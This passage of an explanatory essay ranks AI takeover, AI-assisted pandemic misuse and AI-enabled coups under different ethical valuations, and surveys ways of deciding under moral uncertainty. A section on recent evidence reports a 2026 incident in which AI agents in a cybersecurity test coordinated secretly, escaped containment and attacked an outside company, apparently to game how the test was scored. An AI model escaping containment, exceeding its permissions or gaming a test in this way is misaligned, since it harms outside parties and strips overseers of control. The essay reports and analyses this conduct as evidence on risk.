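Raising the pandemic's w to 0.1 nearly removes the effect of the ethical disagreement on how these two dangers rank. Someone who counts deaths puts misuse first if it is more than ten times as likely as the other danger, and a longtermist does so if it is more than nine times as likely.

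Lowering the takeover's d to 0.05 has the opposite effect. If a takeover would kill no more people than the pandemic, the pandemic ranks first on deaths as soon as it is the more likely of the two, while a longtermist still ranks it first only if it is 90 times as likely. With the probabilities in the first table, the pandemic scores 0.005 on deaths and takeover scores 0.0025, so which risk ranks first depends on the ethical view. However, including forgone benefits puts takeover first again, because survivors who miss out on much longer lives lose nearly as much as the dead.

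If an AI-run future were fairly good and w for the takeover were only 0.3, the takeover's score on the long-term future would fall to 0.015. That is still 15 times the pandemic's score but below the coup's 0.025.

The first table also leaves out the chance that misuse kills everyone. A 0.5% chance would add 0.005 to both of misuse's scores, doubling its death score to 0.01 and raising its long-term future score sixfold to 0.006. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, argued in 2022 that even a maximally terrible engineered pandemic would more likely kill about 99.99% of people than everyone, and that this gives longtermists an extra reason to worry about AI. If he is right, the death score would rise by nearly as much, but the rise in the long-term future score would depend on whether the survivors would rebuild.

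### Does anyone need longtermism to worry about AI?

Some writers think the philosophical argument about future people is mostly a distraction. *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (Nanda, 2022) addresses people who introduce newcomers to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Nanda, an AI safety researcher, is sceptical of the total view and cares more about people alive now than about distant generations, but he thinks this makes basically no difference to what he should do. He argues that if AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, and engineered diseases have at least a 0.1% chance, that is enough to justify working on them.

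Alexander (2022), a blogger, made the same point more bluntly in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. Unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know, so you can want to prevent it without believing anything about people in the year 30,000. He thought longtermists and thoughtful short-termists would reach different conclusions "pretty rarely". To make them disagree, he had to invent a choice between certainly lifting a billion people out of poverty and a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill all ten billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to a short-termist, while a longtermist strongly prefers the chance to prevent the war. He doubted that anyone would ever face such a choice.

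The journalist Matthew Yglesias also argued, in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, that reducing existential risk seems important without any big philosophical ideas. Karnofsky was more cautious in Cold Takes' *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*. He thought the risks from advanced AI were so big and neglected that they would be worth working on even with modest estimates of how many people they might affect, but he was less sure people should work on them if the risks were very small.

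The first table supports Alexander and Nanda on takeover, which ranks first on either measure. It supports them less on pandemics and not at all on the coup. Nanda concedes that a disaster that kills almost everyone is much more plausible than one that kills literally everyone, and that the distinction matters a lot to longtermists and less to him. MacAskill replied to Alexander that developers might solve alignment and people might then use AI to lock in bad values, a danger that a warning about everyone dying would miss. He thought this could lose a large part of the future's expected value.

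MacAskill also doubted that people who care only about the near term agree with longtermists about what to do. He thought any agreement could easily end as more money goes into the field or the evidence changes. People who hear only that AI might kill them may also realise that aligned AI could give them an extremely long and happy life. If they judge the risk to be small compared with that benefit, they may want to build AI faster. Bostrom's and Jones's models show that people who count only their own generation could reach this conclusion.

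### Lifland's reply

Alexander's argument shows that extinction would be terrible for people alive today, but not that preventing it is the best use of money for them. Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, tried to test this by estimating the cost of saving one life, counting only people alive today.

| Type of work | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Preventing existential catastrophe from AI | $375 |
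| Animal welfare (for an equivalent benefit) | $450 |
| Preventing existential catastrophe from biology | $1,000 |
| Preventing nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health, such as malaria nets | $4,500 |

For AI, Lifland started from Ord's estimate of a 10% risk. He took an old estimate by 80,000 Hours that an extra $100 million a year would cut the risk by 1%, read this as 1% of the risk rather than one percentage point, and assumed that the spending would have to last for 30 years. On these assumptions, $3 billion would lower the risk from 10% to 9.9%, saving an average of eight million of the eight billion people alive, at $375 each.

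These figures seem to favour Alexander, because AI comes out 12 times as cost-effective as malaria nets. But Lifland thought the estimates were so rough that he treated options differing by up to 10 or 100 times as approximately equal. A longtermist could multiply the value of preventing extinction by thousands, which would easily outweigh that uncertainty, but someone who counts only people alive today cannot. Lifland thought such a person might still put existential risks first, depending on uncertain claims about how easy the risks are to reduce and how much animals matter.

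One commenter added that the first billion dollars is probably much better spent than later billions, and guessed that extra money now achieves 10 to 100 times less. If that applied to the AI estimate, saving a life would cost between $3,750 and $37,500, so malaria nets might well save more lives per dollar. Another commenter pointed out that Lifland's calculations treat everyone who would die this century as alive now, although many haven't been born. This makes the risks look more important to a presentist than they should.

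Alexander replied that he didn't know what question the numbers were meant to answer. He said that most people choosing between stopping everyone they love from dying and giving chickens bigger cages won't consult a spreadsheet. He also admitted that his view rested on an intuition that human extinction would be extra bad, even compared with many billions of deaths. That intuition counts a loss beyond the deaths themselves, so his position isn't quite the purely short-term one that his original post recommends. Lifland answered that people who choose careers in this field should have coherent reasons, and that it feels somewhat dishonest to leave out a large part of why you care.

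Lifland argues convincingly that near-term danger alone doesn't prove that work on existential risk beats every other cause. But he mostly compares it with malaria nets and animal welfare, and people choosing between AI risks face a narrower question. AI ranks first among the three dangers in his table, even though he counts only people alive today.

### Ranking the risks and ranking the work

A danger can be the worst on the list without being the best one to work on. To compare the work, we multiply each score by the share of the risk that an extra dollar would remove. Suppose, for illustration, that $1 billion would remove 1% of the takeover risk and 10% of the pandemic risk in the first table. The money has these effects:

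| Use of $1 billion | Reduction in death score | Reduction in long-term future score |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing the pandemic | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| Preventing takeover | 0.00025 | 0.00045 |

Work on the pandemic is now better than work on takeover by a factor of two if we count deaths, but work on takeover is better by a factor of 4.5 if we count the long-term future. The choice between them therefore depends on which ethical view we take, even though takeover is the larger risk on both measures. With these scores, work on the pandemic is the better choice if the share of the risk it removes per dollar is more than five times as large as the share removed by work on takeover when we count deaths, or more than 45 times as large when we count the long-term future.

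Both figures are plausible enough to matter. Governments already know how to stockpile protective equipment and monitor wastewater, while researchers disagree about whether any existing method would keep a superintelligent AI system under control. But far fewer people have worked on AI safety than on public health, so the easiest improvements in AI safety may not have been made yet.

Lifland's estimates show how much the ranking of work can depend on this factor, even when the sizes of the two risks stay the same. He used Ord's figures, which make AI about 3.3 times as dangerous as biology. For biology, he started from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumption that $250 billion would cut the risk by 1%, which gives a cost of $104,000 per life and would make work on AI 278 times as cost-effective. He then divided the $104,000 by about 100, because Millett and Snyder-Beattie had called their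 estimate conservative and because work against the worst pandemics also prevents smaller ones. This left AI only 2.7 times as cost-effective.

Some work is valuable on one measure and nearly worthless on the other. A refuge that keeps 10,000 people alive through a plague saves a tiny share of the eight billion people alive today, but it might save the entire future if everyone outside it died. A commenter on Alexander's post made the similar point that longtermists need the risk to fall and stay low permanently, while someone who counts only people alive today needs it to stay low only for those people's lifetimes.

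### Recent evidence on misuse

The probabilities in the first table are assumptions, but researchers have begun to gather evidence on some of the steps that lead to each catastrophe. For misuse, one question is whether AI helps an untrained person do difficult laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly chose half of them to use the best language models then available, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The rest had only the ordinary internet. After eight weeks, 5.2% of the people with AI had completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

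That difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse at the tasks. Only nine participants finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

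AI seems to help much more with work on a computer than with work in a physical laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models got over 17% of the answers right, compared with about 5% for novices using only the internet. In the human studies compared in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), the few trials in physical laboratories found little or no clear benefit, while some of the tests of planning and knowledge found large benefits.

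People disagree about which kind of test matters more. According to a later analysis described in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the laboratory trial understates the risk, because a lack of hands-on skill is less of an obstacle than people think and newer models can accurately guide a user through producing a live virus. The review also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, since they can ask better questions and check the answers. A terrorist group would probably look for someone with that training.

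Developers' own assessments are inconclusive. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it hadn't reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether the company's Beam model helps a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than an existing model, Kimi K3, does. The difference was not statistically significant. The trial involved no laboratory work, and comparing two AI models can't show how much either one helps beyond what the internet already offers. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

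The evidence so far would not change which risk ranks first in the first table. Suppose the 10% chance of a misuse pandemic excluded AI's help, and AI multiplied it by 2.62, the top of Hong and colleagues' range. The chance would be 26%, about five times the chance of takeover, but misuse would have to be ten times as likely as takeover to rank first even on deaths. However, a multiplier from novices using 2025 models may be too low for trained people using 2026 models, and it doesn't measure how many people want to start a pandemic.

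### Recent evidence on loss of control

The most striking recent evidence on takeover comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report (August 2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

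The incident is good evidence for several steps of the takeover argument. The agents did something their developer hadn't intended, cooperated on a large scale, and got out of a system meant to contain them. It is much weaker evidence that AI systems would try to keep power. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, and an agent that breaks rules to do well on a test may stop when the test is over. The humans were also able to regain control.

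How much this should change someone's estimate depends on where they started. A person who already put takeover at 5% may have expected incidents of this kind. A person who put it at 0.1% because they thought AI agents would never escape or cooperate against instructions has lost one of their main reasons for that estimate. Suppose they raise it to 0.4% and keep misuse at 10%. By their estimates, misuse was 100 times as likely as takeover and is now 25 times as likely. Before the incident, they should have ranked misuse above takeover on every measure, but now the ranking depends on whether they count future generations.

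### Where the disagreement lies

Estimates of the chance of takeover differ far more than the ethical thresholds do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 20%, which is 167 times the sceptics' 0.12%. The longtermist's threshold of 90 is only nine times the threshold of 10 for someone who counts deaths.

Suppose that all of this risk is takeover and that both groups put misuse at 10%. For the worried group, takeover comes first on every measure. For the sceptics, misuse is 83 times as likely as takeover, so it comes first if they count only people alive today and just behind takeover if they count the long-term future. But sceptics about takeover may also doubt AI will help terrorists much. If they put misuse at 1%, it is only about eight times as likely as takeover, and takeover again comes first on every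 measure. So misuse ranks first only for people who are much more sceptical about takeover than about misuse.

Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests also disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, and less about present facts or values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy reach opposite conclusions about existential risk, although both think human extinction would be unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks many well-behaved AI systems could contain the bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be final. Whether a failure is recoverable is a question about w, and people can ask it without deciding how much future generations matter.

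Koçak and colleagues' method might miss values that people don't state, but they reply that it does find disagreements over values in another debate, about AI companions. About a third of the guests' disagreements on that topic were over values, because people differed on whether a relationship with a machine could be a good one. The reply is reasonable, but that part of the study is small. The study also doesn't cover how people rank a plague against a dictatorship, where the first table suggests that values matter most.

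In a wider dispute, people who work on present harms from AI, such as biased decisions about jobs and policing, disagree with people who work on catastrophic risks. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces this partly to different estimates of how likely uncontrollable AI is. It also finds that people who work on catastrophic risks mainly want to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, while people who work on present harms want to help those who are worst off. Neither column of the first table reflects concern for the worst off, since both count a loss equally whoever suffers it. Giving extra weight to the poor might raise the score of a pandemic that mostly kills people without hospitals.

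Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the usual labels for this dispute, "near-term" and "long-term", lead people to mix up four things: how advanced the AI is, how far into the future its effects reach, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. A coup using AI could happen soon and with fairly modest systems, yet its effects might last for thousands of years. Someone who called it a near-term risk could mistake a longtermist's concern about it for a short-termist's.

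The advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch rejects this kind of ranking altogether. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp argue that probabilities of unprecedented events are only personal judgements, so multiplying them produces false precision. They also think the method looks neutral but favours extinction risks, because even a 1% chance of affecting a nearly infinite number of future people outweighs any harm to people alive now. Human rights violations, they say, rank lower because they are harder to count.

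The complaint about precision is fair and applies to every number in the first table, but it matters less for a threshold. Someone can believe that misuse isn't ten times as likely as takeover without knowing whether the chance of takeover is 4% or 6%. The complaint about future people is also weaker here than Müller and Spielkamp suggest, because takeover ranks first even when only the deaths of people alive today count. It is stronger against the longtermist's ranking of the coup, because nearly all of the coup's score comes from people who don't exist yet.

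Müller and Spielkamp also describe a route to catastrophe that they think longtermists neglect, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and the world then can't deal with an existential threat. A longtermist could include this in the ranking by raising the probabilities of the coup and the takeover, and would then have a reason to care about present abuses. But Müller and Spielkamp think that adding up benefits and harms can't capture how much some rights matter, and that a larger benefit elsewhere can't justify violating them. Someone who agrees could accept that takeover is the worst danger and still refuse to let a government spy on everyone to prevent it.

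## Ranking risks when unsure which valuation is right

Many people don't fully accept either way of counting. Someone might think it 70% likely that only people alive today matter when we rank catastrophes, and 30% likely that future people matter just as much. Philosophers call percentages like these credences.

This person can put AI takeover first because it had the highest score on both measures in the illustrative table. Second place is harder to assign, because misuse came second on deaths (0.005 against the coup's 0.0005) and the coup came second on the long-term future (0.025 against 0.001 for misuse).

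Some philosophers think the person should follow whichever view is true, even though they can't know which it is. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, call this "singularly unhelpful". Other philosophers have proposed ways to turn credences into a decision, but these methods rank misuse and the coup differently.

### Maximising expected moral value

The most popular method treats uncertainty about ethics like uncertainty about the weather. You multiply what is at stake on each view by your credence in that view, then add up the results. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend this method in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

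The sum makes sense only if both views use the same unit. Greaves and Ord point out a natural one, lives of people alive today, because both views place the same value on extending the life of someone alive today and differ only on whether future people count.

Suppose the long-term future is worth N times as much as all of those lives together. If only people alive today count, misuse is worse than the coup by 0.005 − 0.0005 = 0.0045. If future people count too, that 0.0045 still applies, but the coup also does 0.024 × N more damage to the future. With a credence of c in longtermism, the coup ranks above misuse if:

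c × 0.024 × N > 0.0045

The table shows how small c can be.

| Size of the future compared with the present population | Credence in longtermism that puts the coup first |
|---|---|
| 5 times (40 billion future people) | 3.75%, or 1 in 27 |
| 12,500 times (100 trillion future people) | 0.0015%, or 1 in 67,000 |
| 1 million times | about 2 in 10 million |

The person with a 30% credence should rank the coup above misuse in every row. Almost anyone who takes longtermism at all seriously should do the same, unless they expect humanity's future to be short.

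Greaves and Ord show that this happens with many pairs of views. In one example, humanity will last another million years, with seven billion people per century. The present generation can cut the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of its lifetime wellbeing. This sacrifice is equivalent to losing seven million lives, and it saves 700 million on average. Its net gain on the total view is therefore 99 times its loss on a person-affecting view, so a credence of about 1% in the total view is enough to justify it. In an example about settling 100,000 planets, the ratio is 100 million to one.

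On the total view, the stakes grow without limit as the number of possible future people grows. On person-affecting views, and on the view that only average wellbeing matters, the case against the sacrifice never exceeds a fixed size. A large enough future will therefore make the total view decisive, however low your credence in it. Greaves and Ord call this "overpowering".

Some philosophers think a new life makes the world better only if its wellbeing is above a "critical level", which may be well above that of a life barely worth living. If you have some credence in several such views, they act like a single view with an averaged critical level. A moderate level can make a coup that installs a permanent dictator look worse. Suppose people would have a wellbeing of 100 in a free future and 20 under the dictator. With a critical level of 20, the future under the dictator is worth nothing,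 so the coup loses as much of the future's value as extinction would.

### Fanaticism

The usual objection is that, under this method, an unlikely view can determine what you do. Suppose someone is 99% sure that future people don't count and thinks there could be 100 trillion of them. By this method, the coup scores 24 times as high as misuse, although the person is 99% sure that misuse is worse.

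Critics call this fanaticism, as they do when a longtermist bets on tiny probabilities of preventing a catastrophe. Greaves and Ord compare it with Pascal's Mugging, a story by Bostrom in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any reward you name. You are almost sure he is lying, and most people think you should keep the wallet. But if you give him even a tiny chance of telling the truth, you can name a reward so big that handing over the wallet is the better bet.

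But guarding against unlikely events is often sensible, as with home insurance, so it matters whether the chance that longtermism is right is closer to the chance of a house fire or to that of the mugger keeping his promise. Greaves and Ord think it is closer to that of a fire, because a sizeable minority of the philosophers who study the question accept the total view. They think an honest enquirer should probably give that family of views a credence of at least 1%.

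This is a good reply for someone who gives the long-term valuation at least a 1% chance of being right. It doesn't help someone who gives it a one-in-a-million chance. That person would still have to rank the coup first if the future were a million times as valuable as the present, which looks a lot like handing over the wallet in Pascal's mugging. Greaves and Ord accept that some readers will reject the method for this reason, and say that this reaction doesn't seem unreasonable.

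### Putting the views on an equal scale

A second problem is that many pairs of views have no natural common unit. Greaves and Ord compare four people with a wellbeing of 50 each and sixteen people with a wellbeing of 25 each. The total view ranks the larger group higher, by 400 to 200, and the average view ranks the smaller group higher, by 50 to 25. If we give each view a credence of one half and add up the weighted numbers, the larger group ranks higher. But we could just as well write the average view's numbers as 50 million and 25 million, and then the smaller group ranks higher. Nothing in either view determines which scale is right.

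One solution is to give each view an equal say by rescaling its scores, which philosophers call normalising. The simplest way is to divide each view's scores by its highest, which in our example is always takeover's:

| Source of risk | Score counting deaths, divided by 0.025 | Score counting the long-term future, divided by 0.045 |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 1 | 1 |
| Misuse that causes a pandemic | 0.2 | 0.02 |
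| Coup using AI | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Misuse now ranks above the coup for anyone whose credence in longtermism is below about 25%. The size of the future no longer affects the ranking, because dividing by the top score removes it.

The 25% depends on how we rescale, however. The next table gives some alternatives.

| What we divide each view's scores by | Credence that puts the coup above misuse |
|---|---|
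| The top score | 25% |
| The standard deviation of the three scores | 24% |
| The top score, after adding a nuclear war to the list | 14% |
| The gap between misuse and the coup | 50% |

The nuclear war in the third row has a 10% chance of happening, and would kill half of humanity and destroy 1% of the future's value. It has nothing to do with whether misuse is worse than the coup, but adding it doubles the top score for deaths from 0.025 to 0.05, which halves the weight of the differences between the other risks on that measure.

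Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give a similar example. Abdullah runs a grant programme and can't decide whether animals matter as much as humans. Applicants propose cash transfers to poor communities, leaflets promoting veganism, and the local eradication of a disease. A fourth applicant then asks for money to inject rats with huge numbers of random chemicals in the hope of curing migraines, which neither of his moral views would ever favour. If he gives the two views equal credence and divides each one's scores by the difference between its highest and lowest scores, the disease project ranks first before the rat application arrives, and the cash transfers rank first afterwards.

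Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest leaving out any option that is worse than another option on every view. That solves Abdullah's problem but doesn't help much here. Takeover ranks above misuse and the coup on both measures, so the rule would remove the two dangers we wanted to compare. If we set takeover aside and rescale using only the other two, we get the 50% in the last row. There is no agreed answer on which options to include, and the choice changes the ranking for someone with a 30% credence in longtermism.

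### Following the likeliest view

A simpler method is to act on the view you find most likely and ignore the rest. The person with a 30% credence in longtermism would rank misuse above the coup, and so would anyone else whose credence is below 50%. This method needs no common unit for comparing value across views, and an improbable view can never determine the ranking.

Its best-known fault is that the answer depends on how finely we divide the views. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone who is 90% sure that some form of utilitarianism is true and 10% sure of egoism. If the 90% is spread evenly over ten versions of utilitarianism, each has 9%, and the person must act as an egoist. Longtermism also comes in several versions. Someone might give 20% credence each to the total view, a critical-level view and the view that humanity's future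 achievements matter most, and 40% to counting only people alive today. Under this method they must rank misuse first, although they are 60% sure that the coup is worse.

We can avoid this by choosing the option most likely to be right, whichever view makes it right. But both versions ignore how much is at stake. Someone who is 51% sure of a view on which misuse is slightly worse, and 49% sure of one on which the coup is enormously worse, would have to rank misuse first.

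Newberry and Ord's example of a woman called Kira choosing dinner shows that each method can lead to a different choice. Kira has a 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of animals such as pigs also matters but that of clams doesn't, 10% that all animals matter, and 20% that eating pork is always wrong. If she follows the most likely view, she should have the pork pie, which she enjoys most. Linguine with clams is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50%. If she maximises expected moral value, she should probably choose the lentil curry, because the other dishes are seriously wrong on the views that rule them out.

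### Moral parliaments

Another approach, which Bostrom proposed in 2006 and developed with Ord, is to imagine a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to your credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and you do what they decide. The person in our example would have 70 delegates who count only people alive today and 30 longtermists. Bostrom has since said that the person-affecting stance might be one of the views represented.

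In an ordinary vote, the 70 delegates could win every time and would have no reason to compromise. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest that the delegates should expect a lottery, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Every delegate then has a reason to look for a deal, since even a small group might get its way. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, but the delegates are imaginary, so deceiving them does no harm.

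If the only question is whether misuse or the coup is worse, the delegates have nothing to trade and misuse wins by 70 votes to 30. The parliament is more useful when it has several decisions to make. Suppose a foundation has two grants to give. The table shows how much each option would reduce the two scores, in millionths.

| Grant | Option | Share of risk removed | Reduction in death score | Reduction in long-term future score |
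|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Vaccine research | 1% of misuse | 50 | 10 |
| First | Audits for secret loyalties in AI | 8% of the coup | 40 | 2,000 |
| Second | Wastewater monitoring | 10% of misuse | 500 | 100 |
| Second | Court reforms | 0.5% of the coup | 2.5 | 125 |

The delegates disagree about both grants, but the longtermists care far more about the first and the others about the second. Both groups therefore do better by trading than by holding a lottery on each grant. If they trade and fund audits and wastewater monitoring, the death score falls by 540 and the long-term future score by 2,100. Lotteries would reduce the scores by about 398 and 715 on average.

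However, the trade is possible only if the parliament considers the two grants together. If it votes on them one at a time, the 70 delegates choose vaccine research and then wastewater monitoring. The death score then falls by only ten more than it would under the trade, and the longtermists lose nearly everything they wanted. Newberry and Ord admit this is a serious difficulty. Ideally, one session would cover every decision in a person's life, but nobody could carry that out. They recommend using common sense to decide which decisions to consider together.

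A parliament's rankings can also be circular. With three equally likely views, one majority could rank misuse as worse than the coup, another the coup as worse than takeover, and a third takeover as worse than misuse. Newberry and Ord think that avoiding fanaticism almost requires accepting something like this. They cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead's result that every way of handling uncertainty is either reckless about tiny probabilities, too timid about them, or inconsistent across choices.

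### Bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the voting with a formula from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. For each view, you calculate how much better an option is than what would happen if bargaining failed. You raise each gain to the power of your credence in that view, multiply the results together, and choose the option with the highest product. An option that does fairly well on both views usually beats one that is excellent on one and terrible on the other.

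Suppose a foundation can spend $100 million on preventing misuse, preventing the coup, or both, and that each dollar does as much good as the last. If each side would get its worst outcome when they fail to agree, the formula splits the money in proportion to the credences, so $70 million goes to misuse and $30 million to the coup, which many people would find sensible.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are more reserved in their praise, because the formula rates splitting the money no higher than a lottery with a 70% chance of giving all $100 million to misuse and a 30% chance of giving it all to the coup. People who like splitting their donations usually wouldn't accept the lottery. The formula also requires an assumption about the outcome if bargaining fails, and there is no fact about what that would be, since the bargaining never takes place. Under some assumptions, a view with a tiny credence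 can still determine the result.

The formula's answers, like a parliament's, depend on how we group decisions. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to help homeless people or to reduce extinction risk. She has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Under the formula, if she takes the decisions separately, she should toss a coin for each, including the killing. If she takes them together, she should let the two die and fund work to reduce extinction risk, which is nearly the best outcome by the standards of each view. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that at least one version of maximising expected moral value is better than bargaining, although they think someone very worried about fanaticism might disagree.

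### Dividing the budget

Funders can also give each view its own share of the money. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, describes a version of bargaining that starts by dividing resources in proportion to credence in each view. Karnofsky, in *Worldview Diversification* (2016), explained why the grant-making organisation he then led put significant resources behind several "worldviews", or sets of debatable moral and factual beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving.

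His main argument relies on diminishing returns. He guessed that for causes such as the risks from advanced AI, giving ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose one of ten worldviews is five times as good a guide as each of the others, and a tenth of the budget does one unit of good under an ordinary worldview and five under the best. Putting the whole budget into the best worldview then does ten units of good, while dividing it equally does 5 + 9 = 14.

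We can apply his guess to the $100 million by assuming that ten times the money does twice as much good at any scale, and that the full sum would remove the same fraction of either risk. Spending $70 million on misuse and $30 million on the coup would then achieve about 97% of the reduction in the death score that spending everything on misuse would. It would also achieve about 73% of the reduction in the long-term future score that spending everything on the coup would.

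Someone who maximises expected moral value would still reject this split. If the future is worth a million times the present population and they have 30% credence in longtermism, they would put about 99% of the money into preventing the coup, despite the steep diminishing returns. Karnofsky acknowledged that his argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude. He knew that some people favoured the far future even if the arguments for it were more than 99% likely to be wrong. He didn't share their confidence in the calculation, and considered the plausible worldviews roughly comparable.

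He also offered a moral argument. Donors with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will give some to the others' causes. The rich donor would lose at most about half of the good they could have done, as judged by their own values, and the others would gain a great deal. This argument doesn't require anyone to compare the values.

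The best-known weakness of worldview diversification is that it doesn't tell a funder how to divide the money. Karnofsky said he wasn't proposing equal shares and left the question for later. The result also depends on how we count worldviews, as it does when we follow the most likely view. A funder who treats longtermism as one worldview and global health, animal welfare and scientific research as three will spend differently from one who splits longtermism into two, one focused on extinction and one on power concentration.

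Funders have used this method. In December 2016, Karnofsky's organisation, then called Open Philanthropy, listed it among the factors it used to set budgets for different causes. A January 2018 update, quoted in Raemon's *OpenPhil's "Update on Cause Prioritization / Worldview Diversification"* (2018), named a "long-termist" worldview among those the organisation found most important when allocating capital. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, warns that some of Karnofsky's 2016 post may be out of date, so these documents are evidence of its practice at the time. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, say that philanthropists already use something like proportional splitting to distribute billions of dollars.

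### When the method doesn't matter

All of these methods rank takeover first in the example because it has the highest score on both measures. Changing the credences or rescaling the scores does not lower its rank. Every delegate in the parliament would vote for it, and a funder who divided the budget would put it first in both halves.

A ranking that both valuations support is more reassuring than a result from any single method, because each method has a serious fault and philosophers haven't agreed on which to use. People can accept such a ranking without choosing between methods, or even knowing their own credences precisely.

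Partial agreement between valuations also helps, as Lewis points out in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*. Preventing extinction has some value even on a person-affecting view, so it gains support in a moral parliament however many delegates hold that view.

But agreement about takeover depends on the estimates, since the coup ranks above it on the long-term measure if takeover's w is only 0.3. The views can also disagree about which work is best even when they agree about the biggest danger, as when $1 billion removed 10% of the pandemic risk but only 1% of the takeover risk. The table shows what credence in longtermism would change the answer in each case. Where the value of the future matters, the table assumes it is a million times that of the present population.

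| Method | Coup ranks above takeover, if takeover's w is 0.3 | Work on takeover beats work on the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising expected moral value | above 2.5 in a million | above 7 in 10 million |
| Dividing by each view's top score | above 71% | above 39% |
| Following the likeliest view | above 50% | above 50% |

Someone with a 30% credence in longtermism who maximises expected moral value would rank the coup above takeover in the first case and choose work on takeover in the second. With either of the other methods, the same person would keep takeover first in the first case and fund work on the pandemic in the second.
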